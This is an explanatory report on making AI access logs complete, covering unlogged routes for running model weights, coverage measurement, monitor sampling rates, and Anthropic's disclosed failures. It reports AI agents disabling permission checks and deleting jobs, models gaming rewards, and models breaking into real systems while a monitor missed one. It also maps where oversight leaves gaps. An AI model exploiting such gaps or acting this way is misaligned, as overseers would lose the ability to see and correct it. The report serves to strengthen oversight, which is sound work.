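# Unlogged use of frontier AI models: how to make an access log complete, and how to judge whether it is

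## What it means for a log of model use to be complete

An access log is a record of who used an AI model, when, and for what input or job. AI developers keep these logs to bill customers, trace faults and catch people using a model for fraud. More recently, AI governance researchers have proposed using them to detect secret use by a few people inside a company that builds very capable models, who might be trying to gain power they have no right to. A log of everything the model does for anyone would give colleagues, directors or a government a chance to notice.

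A log of model use is complete if it has an entry for every use of the model. A log can easily miss some uses, because developers tend to write it only on the server that receives requests, while the model can run in many places.

### One request, two ways of running it

A large language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, so it fits on an ordinary disk. The training software regularly saves a copy of the model, partly in case of a crash. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, can run as a model in its own right. Running a trained model on an input to get an output is called inference.

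Suppose an employee asks the company's internal assistant to summarise a contract. The assistant sends the text and the employee's credentials to a gateway, the server that receives requests to a model, checks who sent them and records them. The gateway confirms that this account may use this model, then writes a log entry with the account, the time, the name of the model and the input. After writing the entry, it passes the text to a group of machines whose AI chips already hold the model's weights in memory. Those machines split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and use the weights to compute the summary one token at a time. The gateway receives the answer, adds it to the log entry and sends it back to the assistant, which shows it to the employee.

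So the gateway creates the log entry, and the model's computation doesn't depend on it. A researcher who can read the company's model storage can load the same checkpoint onto a research machine, start a short program and paste in the same contract. The summary will be just as good, but the log will have no entry because the gateway received no request.

Nobody in this example has broken a rule. Researchers load weights directly to test a model, retrain it or study its inner workings. A route is any combination of stored weights, chips and software on which the model can run, and a large developer may have many.

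### Completeness, integrity and review

A log has integrity if nobody can change or delete an entry unnoticed. Engineers have good tools for ensuring this, but those tools don't make a log complete, though it is easy to assume they do.

The best-known technique is the hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and a small change to the data produces a different fingerprint. For each entry *e*ᵢ, the logging software computes a fingerprint *h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁) from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If an administrator later alters entry 400, fingerprint 400 and every later one stop matching. The administrator could recompute the rest of the chain or cut off its end, so a careful company regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party who can detect either change. Append-only storage is more direct, since it accepts new entries but doesn't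 allow old ones to be overwritten or erased.

Suppose that on Tuesday the gateway handled 1,000 requests and the research machine handled one. An auditor recomputes the chain and finds all 1,000 links in order, entries numbered consecutively from 1 to 1,000, and no deletions in the storage system. The log is still missing a use, because the contract on the research machine never reached the software that computes fingerprints.

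Completeness does depend on integrity, though. If an administrator can delete entries without being noticed, a complete log may later have gaps.

Completeness is also separate from whether anyone reads the entries. In April 2025 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that developers' use of their own models was largely unmonitored, where monitoring means logging the use, analysing the logs and acting on the results. Adler relied on public materials, so he could establish only that companies had not shown they were monitoring. Practice has since changed. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, frontier companies now have separate AI models review transcripts of what their internal AI agents did, and human reviewers examine whatever those models flag. Neither the models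 nor the human reviewers can check activity for which no transcript exists.

A log entry can also contain very little. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company does not keep eligible API customers' prompts or responses after processing a request. A gateway can still record that the request took place and which account sent it. Such a log could be complete in the sense used here but give a later investigator little to examine. OpenAI notes that some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions, and it is previewing a system meant to detect them while keeping its zero-retention commitment to customers.

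### Two older versions of the problem

The US Air Force faced the same difficulty when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The hard case was a malicious user with a valid account. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed building such systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test in full.

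"Always" is the hardest part of the requirement to meet. Anderson reasoned that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to test. One Honeywell computer of the time failed this requirement. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even while doing work on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system as part of the monitor did not solve the problem, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test exhaustively.

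By the mid-1970s the requirement was called complete mediation, which means that the system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, maintenance and crash recovery. A logging system can do less than a reference monitor, since it only has to record uses, not refuse them. But it must sit in the same position, where no use can bypass it. If research machines can read the weights without going through the gateway, then by Anderson's reasoning the whole research cluster is part of the logging system, and a cluster where hundreds of people run newly written code is neither tamper-proof nor small.

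Accountants rarely control the systems they examine, so they ask how an outsider could tell that something is missing. *AS 1105* is the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It separates several claims that a company makes when it publishes accounts. One, "existence or occurrence", includes the claim that the recorded transactions took place. Another, "completeness", is the claim that the accounts include every transaction they should.

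Auditors test occurrence and completeness in opposite directions. To test occurrence, an auditor picks an entry in the ledger and looks for the invoice behind it. To test completeness, the auditor starts from documents outside the ledger and looks for the matching entry. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, explains that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, so the sample has to come from a source that contains the omissions. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, an auditor can sample shipping documents, because goods that left the warehouse should match a sale. PCAOB also gives the example of confirming recorded receivables, the sums customers owe, which cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded ones. Enlarging the sample would not help, even if the auditor confirmed every recorded receivable.

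Checking the entries in a model's access log cannot show whether any are missing. If an auditor drew 500 entries and employees confirmed sending every request, the auditor would know only that those 500 were genuine. Finding unlogged requests requires a trace that a run leaves whether or not anyone logs it, such as chip time or electricity use, much as auditors use shipping documents to find unrecorded sales. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence from inside it, so a cloud provider's record of chip time should count for more than one kept by the team that runs the gateway. Asking staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works.

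### Coverage, and what to divide by

Completeness is all or nothing, and a real log will usually fall somewhere short of it. Coverage measures how far short:

coverage = logged use ÷ total use

How complete a log is depends heavily on whether use is counted in requests or in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Suppose that in one week, 990,000 requests go through a developer's gateway and 10,000 run on its research machines. The gateway requests are mostly short questions that take about 29 seconds of chip time each, while the requests on research machines are long agent tasks that take 12 minutes each.

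| | Requests | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Through the gateway, logged | 990,000 | 8,000 |
| On research machines, unlogged | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Coverage | 99% | 80% |

Both figures are correct. If a share *f* of requests goes unlogged and each takes *k* times as much chip time as a logged one, the log covers a share (1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f* + *fk*) of chip time. Here *f* is 0.01 and *k* is just under 25. If *k* were 100, the logged 99% of requests would account for about half of the chip time.

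Chip-hours are usually the better unit when the concern is a small group using a model on a large scale, because they track how much work the model did. The percentage logged should be reported with the absolute amount left unlogged, because even a small unlogged share can be a lot of use. A developer that uses a million chip-hours a day on inference and logs 99.9% of them leaves 1,000 unlogged, which is about 42 chips running around the clock. At 29 chip-seconds a request, that is enough for more than 120,000 short questions every day.

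Coverage is logged use divided by total use. Anyone with the log can add up the logged use, but total use includes the uses that the log lacks. A developer that estimates total use from the gateway's own traffic will arrive at a coverage close to 100% however much use happens elsewhere. The estimate has to come from another source, such as a count of requests or chip time. Requests are hard to count on a research machine, where one script may draw a million samples from a model in a single batch. Chips are easier to count, but they also train models, run other software and sit idle, so someone has to work out how much of their time went on inference with the weights in question. Someone also has to decide which weights those are, and whether a retrained copy counts as the same model. Two auditors who answered these questions differently could report quite different coverage for the same week.

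### Why the missing entries matter

Most of the model use that a log misses at an AI company is probably mundane, such as test runs, abandoned experiments and scripts somebody forgot to stop. The argument for closing the gap depends on who else might use it to run a model unlogged.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI could help insiders seize a state. Seizing a state has always taken many people, any of whom can refuse or reveal the plan. AI that surpasses human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design could do much of their work, and the leaders of the company or government project that built it would be best placed to direct it. Forethought expects access to the strongest models to narrow as they become more dangerous. However, a chief executive could demand access without restrictions or monitoring,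 citing productivity or legal liability, and a head of state could do so citing national security. Employees would find either demand hard to resist.

Preparations for a coup can look like lawful work for long stretches. Lobbying is legal, and finding a software flaw is the first step towards repairing it as well as exploiting it, so a suspicious pattern may emerge only over many sessions. For this reason, companies are advised to log internal use and review it afterwards, in addition to training models to refuse and monitoring them in real time. One option Forethought suggests for models without guardrails against misuse is to allow access only through interfaces that log and monitor use. Forethought also recommends security measures that hold against even the most senior executives.

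The unlogged share is more worrying than its size suggests, because someone with a plan to hide will choose the unlogged research machine over the gateway. The missing 1% of requests is therefore not a random sample, and a pattern that takes many sessions to see may go unnoticed if the most revealing sessions are missing.

A leader determined to seize power could order the logging switched off, and Forethought concedes that such a person could remove many of its safeguards. But it argues that many would-be plotters are opportunists who act only if an easy opening appears, and that well-established measures are harder to remove. This argument seems strongest when the log is complete, because anyone who wants to use a model unlogged then has to ask someone else to grant an exemption, which they wouldn't need if an unlogged route already existed.

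Other writers make a similar recommendation out of broader concerns. Customers and journalists can see something of what a model does when a company sells access to it, but outsiders can learn little about internal use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. They see two main dangers, undetected accumulation of power and loss of control over the AI itself, and propose rules on who may use internal systems, enforced by technical monitoring and human review. Adler is concerned mostly with the AI. Companies use their models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests, and a deceptive model could do damage in either job. At a minimum, Adler wants companies to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on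 anything that looks wrong. Adler's stronger proposal is to run every internal use inside a system that can intervene immediately.

### What complete logging would cost

Text logs cost little to store. A million requests of 10,000 tokens each take up roughly 40 gigabytes, at about four bytes a token. The larger expenses are the engineers who must move every research tool onto a logged path and the people who review the logs. The log is also sensitive because it contains unreleased research and private questions, and a company's lawyers may not want it to exist. Forethought accepts that many of its proposed security measures could create legal risk or reduce productivity.

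Staff may object to the surveillance. Meta offers a recent, though imperfect, comparison. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes an internal tool that captures actions such as mouse movements and button clicks in certain applications to train AI agents. An anonymous source told LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, that this would only make employees uncomfortable and push them to do their real work on other devices. If that is right, intrusive logging can make a record less complete. But one unnamed person's prediction is weak evidence, and Meta's tool collects far more than a log of model use would. A log placed where requests reach the weights would also still record a request sent from a personal phone. Staff who dislike the log are more likely to press for exceptions to it. Limiting who may read the entries, and for what reason, would address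 part of the objection. Leaving out the content would address more of it but make the record less useful.

Research speed is the hardest of the three to set aside. Much research involves inspecting a model's internal calculations or changing its weights, which a gateway built for questions and answers does not allow. Forethought points out that technical staff frequently fine-tune models (train them further on new data), and that any such run could produce a model that ignores its original rules. It calls for more research on that problem and offers no ready solution. It also argues that companies are more likely to adopt measures that cause little friction, and to keep them when under pressure. If using the logged path added an hour to every experiment, a company would soon grant many exemptions, each for a good reason.

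## Listing every route by which the weights can be run

If an auditor asks an AI company how its staff use its models, the company will probably list the services it has deliberately set up and named, such as the customer API, the internal assistant and the coding agent. The researcher who loaded a checkpoint and pasted in a contract used a short program that would not be on that list.

Questionnaires have the same weakness. A survey question in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) lets companies report whether they log all inputs and outputs from internal use and keep them for at least 30 days. A company could answer yes in good faith while thinking only of its internal assistant. Anthropic has set itself the broader goal of keeping central logs of all critical AI development activities, according to its August 2026 report, which the blogger thezvi quotes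 in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Someone still has to decide which activities are critical, and will naturally think of the ones they already know about.

It is safer to start the list from the stored weights and the chips that can reach them, because every route needs both. A company has good reasons to know where they are, since the weights are its most valuable secret and the chips are its largest expense.

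### From stored weights to chips

The person building the inventory first lists every place that holds a full copy of the weights, including the main model store, the training cluster's file system, the disks of individual servers, backups and any partner's account. They then list every group of chips with enough combined memory to hold the model. The company's access rules then show which groups of chips can read which copies, and which people or automated accounts may start a job on those chips.

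Suppose a developer stores its weights in five places and has six groups of chips, which makes 30 possible pairs. The access rules permit 12 of these pairs, and known services account for seven of the 12. Each of the other five is either an unlisted route or an unneeded permission that the developer can remove.

An evaluation cluster with no access to the training store can still run the weights if a nightly job copies checkpoints from that store to a shared disk that the cluster can read. Whoever compiles the inventory therefore has to follow each copying job to its destination, add that destination to the list of stores, and repeat until no new ones turn up.

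Storage permissions also don't cover machines already serving a model. These hold the weights in chip memory, and anyone who can send them a request over the internal network can get an answer without opening the weight files. The inventory therefore needs to list the running model servers and the machines and accounts each accepts requests from.

Developers should already have much of this information. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also set its clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Both changes require someone to examine who and what can reach the weights. But the company made them mainly to protect against theft and break-ins, and blocking outbound traffic has no effect on a run that stays inside the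 cluster.

### What a run leaves behind

Even without a use log, most runs leave some trace. The most common is an entry in the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. The entry normally shows the account, the machines, and the start and end times, but not the inputs, so a job that tests a model on 10,000 questions can look the same as one that holds 10,000 private conversations. The entry may also be short-lived. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters, deletes its event records after an hour unless an administrator changes the setting.

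A storage service can record which account read which file. Amazon, Google and Microsoft leave this record off in their main cloud storage services until the customer turns it on. Even then, the record shows only that someone loaded the weights, and a server can load them once and answer questions for weeks.

Network equipment can record flows, meaning which machine sent how many bytes to which other machine, and when. Loading a large model from central storage produces a very large flow, but the questions and answers that follow produce tiny ones. A test machine that isn't managed by the scheduler and has the weights on its own disk may leave no record at all.

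Developers publish little about their internal records, so the table describes what common cluster and cloud software does by default. An auditor would have to check each row at the company being audited.

| Route | Who can start a run | Record left by default | What a use log would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production gateway | Customers and staff with an account | Gateway entry | The person behind a shared account; the content, if the company has agreed not to keep it |
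| Internal endpoints for staff | Employees and the AI agents working for them | Gateway entry if the endpoint has a gateway, otherwise a network flow at most | Requests sent directly to the model server; the employee behind an agent |
| Research and training clusters | Researchers with cluster access | Scheduler entry; storage read if switched on | Inputs, outputs and the number of uses |
| Reinforcement learning | The training team | One scheduler entry for the whole run, often with some saved transcripts | Most individual attempts, and the version of the weights behind each |
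| Evaluation systems | Evaluators, and software that tests each new checkpoint | Scheduler entry and a file of scores | Inputs and outputs, unless the test software saves them |
| Shadow deployments | Engineers who prepare releases | Gateway entry for the original request; network flow to the candidate | The candidate's run and its output |
| Contractor and human-feedback platforms | Contractors | Gateway entry under the platform's account | The individual contractor |
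| Cloud partners | The partner's customers and some of its administrators | Entry at the partner's gateway | Whatever the partner does not share |
| Outside testers who host the model | The testers' staff | Record of the transfer of the weights | Every run |
| Backups and copied checkpoints | Anyone who can restore or read a copy | Storage read if switched on, otherwise nothing | Every run, and often the existence of the copy |

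### Routes that are easy to undercount

A large company may have several internal endpoints with different rules. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its newest ones, which would be unnecessary if every internal request took the same path. The company also excludes some non-coding use from its automated monitoring. In a passage that thezvi quotes, it says that "most" of this traffic is logged, which implies that some is not.

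In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and each attempt is inference. A grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A run with 1,000 rounds, 512 tasks per round and 16 attempts per task produces about 8.2 million outputs, but the scheduler may have a single entry for all of them. Keeping every transcript would take only roughly 330 gigabytes if each has 10,000 tokens. A log could reasonably hold one entry for the run, provided the entry points to the transcripts and names the approved set of tasks, so that an auditor can check that the prompts came from that set. Each transcript also needs to include the round number, because the weights change after every round.

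Evaluation systems also produce a large volume of transcripts, which may be scattered. When Anthropic widened a search for models that had reached the internet during tests, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from evaluations, reinforcement learning and other sources, including a set that an earlier search had missed. The company had evidently kept a great deal, but a log also needs an index that lets someone find everything in it.

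A shadow deployment runs a candidate model on copies of real requests, so that engineers can compare it with the current model before any customer depends on it. The customer's request reaches the gateway, which logs it and passes it to the current model. Other software sends a copy to the candidate, then stores the candidate's answer for comparison or discards it. The log therefore records the current model's use but not the candidate's. If the company copies 5% of 20 million daily requests, the candidate handles a million unlogged requests a day. This is fairly easy to fix, because the copying software can write a second log entry with the candidate's name and the original request's identifier.

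Human-feedback platforms employ contractors to talk to a model and rate its answers. The platform typically sends all their requests from one account, so the log can have an entry for every use without identifying any of the users. At Anthropic, about 50,000 people used one such route over most of a year. To make each entry traceable to a contractor, the platform has to pass along an identifier for each one, or keep its own record and let the auditor match it to the log.

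Whether an outside tester is a separate route depends on whether it holds the weights or only sends requests. Anthropic recommends a sealed test environment whose only outside connection is to the model's own API. The developer then receives every request and can log it, though perhaps only under the testing organisation's name. A tester or cloud partner that runs the model on its own machines is a separate route, and the developer depends on that organisation's log. If the partner has promised its customers that the developer won't see their prompts, the two companies may be able to share only counts and times.

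Backups belong in the inventory, though people tend to leave them out because a copy on disk can't be used until someone loads it. A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days writes 2,160 of them, and each one the company keeps is a possible route. Developers do go back to old checkpoints. In February 2026, after noticing that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. The checkpoints abandoned in a case like this also belong in the inventory for as long as they exist, because they are probably almost as capable as the final model, even if they may be less pleasant to work with.

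### Why unreleased models matter most

Developers use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before the public can, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally by February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launch. The period seems to have become shorter since then. GPT-5 had three documented weeks of outside testing, though OpenAI's own use may have begun earlier.

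Some models are used internally but never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of Model 2, one of many exploratory versions that the company trains without intending to release them. Unreleased models aren't always far ahead of released ones. Anthropic described Model 2 as only "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", its strongest model available to outsiders at the time. But even a small lead matters more if the internal version also lacks safeguards.

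Developers often keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the safeguards that lead a public model to refuse dangerous requests. They have sound reasons to do so. For example, Anthropic used a helpful-only Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols, because a model that kept refusing would have shown little of what it could do. The same version would also suit an insider planning something illegal, because it would rarely refuse to help.

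A new model also tends to reach the best-logged route last. Its weights first run on the training cluster, during reinforcement learning and automatic evaluations. Researchers try promising checkpoints, and the company later gives more of its staff access. The model moves to a shadow deployment, and then to the production gateway, only near release. For much of the time that it is ahead of any model outside the company, it can run only on the routes with the weakest records.

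Staff can start using a model before its training has finished. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that staff widely used Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development. A log that starts on the official deployment date will miss this early use, so it would be better to start with the first checkpoint that anyone might find useful.

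The usual definitions of internal deployment are also too narrow for an inventory. Charnock and colleagues count models that a company uses for privileged tasks such as AI research or generating training data, while Stix and colleagues count systems available only inside the company that built them. A forgotten checkpoint on a research disk may fit neither definition, but someone could still run it. Delaney and colleagues accept that a company using several similar models internally may report on the riskiest one and explain why its argument covers the rest. That is sensible for a risk report, but an access log has to cover every model, because someone looking for an unlogged model could use any that was left out.

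Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose what share of their internal inference goes to internally deployed models, in chip-hours or tokens averaged over a month, and roughly how many employees have access. Both figures would help an auditor, but the published share will be too low if the developer has overlooked a research cluster that mostly runs unreleased models.

### How few chips one copy needs

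Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number. Sixteen bits are two bytes, so the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and Rubin accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, each have 288 gigabytes of memory:

2,000 ÷ 288 ≈ 6.9

Seven chips could just hold the weights, but the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Eight chips is more realistic and leaves about 300 gigabytes free. A single server commonly holds eight chips, which would be 0.008% of a cluster of 100,000.

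The result is much the same with older hardware. Nvidia's older H100 chips have 80 gigabytes each, so the weights alone would fill 25 of them. Four servers with eight chips each, or 0.032% of the cluster, would be enough. A copy stored at four bits per weight would fit on two of the newer chips.

One server can do a useful amount of work. If it produces 500 tokens a second across all its tasks, it will write about 43 million tokens a day, enough for 4,300 agent tasks of 10,000 tokens each. A plan that needed millions of agents at once would take up far more of the cluster and be much harder to hide, but a few people who wanted help with planning or hacking might need only one server.

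An inventory cannot leave out a cluster for being small. If a company left out every cluster of fewer than 100 chips, each omitted cluster could hold up to 12 copies of the model.

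## Gaps that developers have found in their own records

Most of what the public knows about missing records at AI developers comes from one company's account of itself, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was published on 14 August and covers events up to mid-July. The report includes a detailed appendix on how the company monitors its staff's use of its models. It also describes several occasions when the records failed. In one case, nobody could reconstruct what had happened. In others, the company had stored the evidence but didn't find it until months later.

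### An agent with no record

An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents to do parts of the work, and because of outdated instructions, they ran with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted many jobs on the cluster, and the company discovered the agents only because of the deletion.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that document by the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic neither logged this employee's use nor covered it with offline monitoring, the automated review of transcripts after the fact. thezvi describes the use only as unmonitored, which is a weaker claim because a company can save a transcript that no monitor checks. The stronger claim better fits what happened afterward. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs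 and made a mistake, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record to check. A saved transcript would have given investigators the agent's reasoning and commands to examine.

Anthropic learned of this unrecorded use because the agent deleted jobs and colleagues complained. If the agent had spent the same hours reading files or drafting a plan, they would have had nothing to complain about. The case therefore shows that unrecorded use happened at Anthropic at least once, but it reveals very little about how often it happens.

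Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping their permission checks, but those controls don't create the missing record. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the company concedes that its offline monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on its most sensitive clusters.

### Eleven months without alerts

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block requests that could help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers blocked nothing on the company's human-feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* traces the failure to a single setting meant only for internal use. The setting turned off both the blocking and the logging of the classifiers' alerts, so a conversation that should have raised an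 alarm never reached a reviewer.

The roughly 50,000 people who used these platforms had about 133 million exchanges with the models during those months, an average of about 2,700 each. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors had no screening that would have stopped a would-be attacker.

In this case the transcripts survived. Once Anthropic knew about the problem, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent on the platforms in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately ask for harmful material. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

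That is fairly reassuring. Anthropic adds that the conversations were mostly short, whereas a weapon-maker would need repeated help over weeks. But a contractor with 2,700 exchanges could get repeated help through many short conversations. To rule that out, reviewers would have to group the transcripts by contractor, which is difficult if a platform sends everyone's requests from a single account.

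An auditor who checked these platforms only for a complete access log might have found nothing wrong. But nobody can read 133 million exchanges, so in practice the alerts determine which ones a person looks at. The fault should have been easy to spot, because the number of alerts would have stayed at zero for eleven months while red-teamers were sending the kind of request that the classifiers are meant to catch.

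Nobody seems to have been checking the human feedback platforms. Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February while the gap was still open, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic has since raised its assessment of what the risk was in February from "very low" to "low". It also now thinks it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere undetected.

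### Records that nobody reads

Anthropic uses two AI monitors to review internal use offline. One, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only what the model wrote. The other, based on Opus 4.8, also reads what the model received. Each monitor checks a much larger share of some kinds of traffic than others, and the table gives the rates that thezvi quotes from the report. "Tools" are programs that a model can operate, such as a command line. The last column shows the calculated chance that a monitor checks at least one of 100 requests, 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, assuming it picks each request independently with probability *p*.

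| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked | Chance of checking at least one request in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written-out reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | 100% | 100% |
| Other outputs with written-out reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 99% |
| Actions with a possible impact, from the most common coding agents | Input and output | 25% | Over 99.9% |
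| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% | 18% |
| All traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, not consistently | 2% |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. In total, it reads about half of the tokens from agent software, according to ai.rud.is. These figures apply to most internal users, but not all.

An ordinary conversation in which the model uses no tools falls in the bottom row. Anthropic reasons that a step without tools cannot do harm, which makes more sense when the worry is an agent that deletes files than when it is a person who wants advice. thezvi objects that a model could plan, or try to persuade its user, in steps that no monitor examines.

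The monitors also look mainly for misbehaviour by the model, such as deceiving its user, sabotaging its task or hiding from oversight. A model that did as an employee asked and helped with an illegal plan would be doing none of those things. The monitors might still flag some such plans, because their instructions also cover weakening Anthropic's security and undermining decisions within major governments. Anthropic aims to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by human insiders too, but it has not yet reached that goal.

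A filter then removes common false alarms from what the monitors flag, and researchers read the rest, about 50 sequences of agent actions a week. According to thezvi, the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the cases Anthropic tested, it also removed most of the genuine alarms. In early 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, spent three weeks testing the monitoring and found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

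Reviewing only a small sample of a log's entries doesn't make the log incomplete, because anyone with a reason to look can still check the rest. Anthropic learned only through an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and its logs were good enough for it to then investigate what the contractors had done.

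### Searching old transcripts

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, Anthropic began its largest searches of its own records to find out whether its own models had done anything similar. In one kind of cybersecurity test, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but some of the test environments were connected by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

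The first search covered 141,006 runs in which staff thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. US Representative Casar's office later complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether there were others.

In August, while preparing transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that its search had missed. These included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. Anthropic had held the transcript for about seven months by then.

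Staff had chosen which transcripts to search based on where they believed the internet was reachable, and they were wrong about some test environments. A similar mistake makes an inventory of named services unreliable. Anthropic's next search covered 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. Software checked the transcripts themselves for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, just under 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

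The count therefore rose from three incidents to four. The four incidents cover seven runs, because one of them consisted of four runs against the same target. The count excludes a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

Finding all four known incidents again is a useful but weak check on the search. A method that caught only half of all such incidents would still catch all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. If the agent that deleted the jobs left no transcript, no search of transcripts could have found it.

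The January incident also shows why it matters how long a company keeps its records. A company that deleted its transcripts after 30 days, the minimum in the Future of Life Institute's survey question, would have had nothing left from January by the time anyone looked. It would also have lost the contractors' conversations, the oldest of which were about eleven months old when the gap was discovered.

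A monitor can also read a transcript and still miss an incident. Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They would have missed the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated its reasoning as sound. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

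### What Anthropic had changed by the end of August

On 31 August Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier work on monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but mostly it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then built a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic added a similar classifier to its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, some of which were still paused at the end of the month. It also moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests into stronger isolation and asked outside testers of models with reduced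 safeguards to monitor their runs continuously.

Anthropic also ran monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. In tests that used its own isolation software, it found no case of a model breaking through to anything outside. It did find several misconfigurations that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

Offline monitoring now covers "most other forms" of staff's work with frontier agents, which is the most important change for internal use. It should shrink the group of employees whose agents nobody reviews, but "most" still leaves some out, and Anthropic gives no new sampling rates. The company has also made unexpected behaviour on its machines easier to see, which could help it notice a run that bypasses the gateway. However, none of the changes it lists requires every run of the weights to produce a record. Most are meant to catch a model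 doing something dangerous, and an employee quietly using a checkpoint on a research machine might not trigger any of them.

### What other developers have published

OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear to have published anything similar about gaps in the records of their own models' use. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about their offline monitoring. In August, The Next Web wrote that no rival had released anything comparable to Anthropic's disclosures about its safeguards. OpenAI's July disclosure was about models that escaped from a test environment, which is a failure of containment rather than logging.

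OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. It recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment. Anthropic's sampling rates come close to this, but an outsider can't work out the overall share without knowing the volume of traffic in each category.

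A company that searches 481 million transcripts will find problems that a company with no search will miss, so Anthropic's reported failures don't show that its records are worse than its competitors'. Anthropic has said that it publishes its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same ones.

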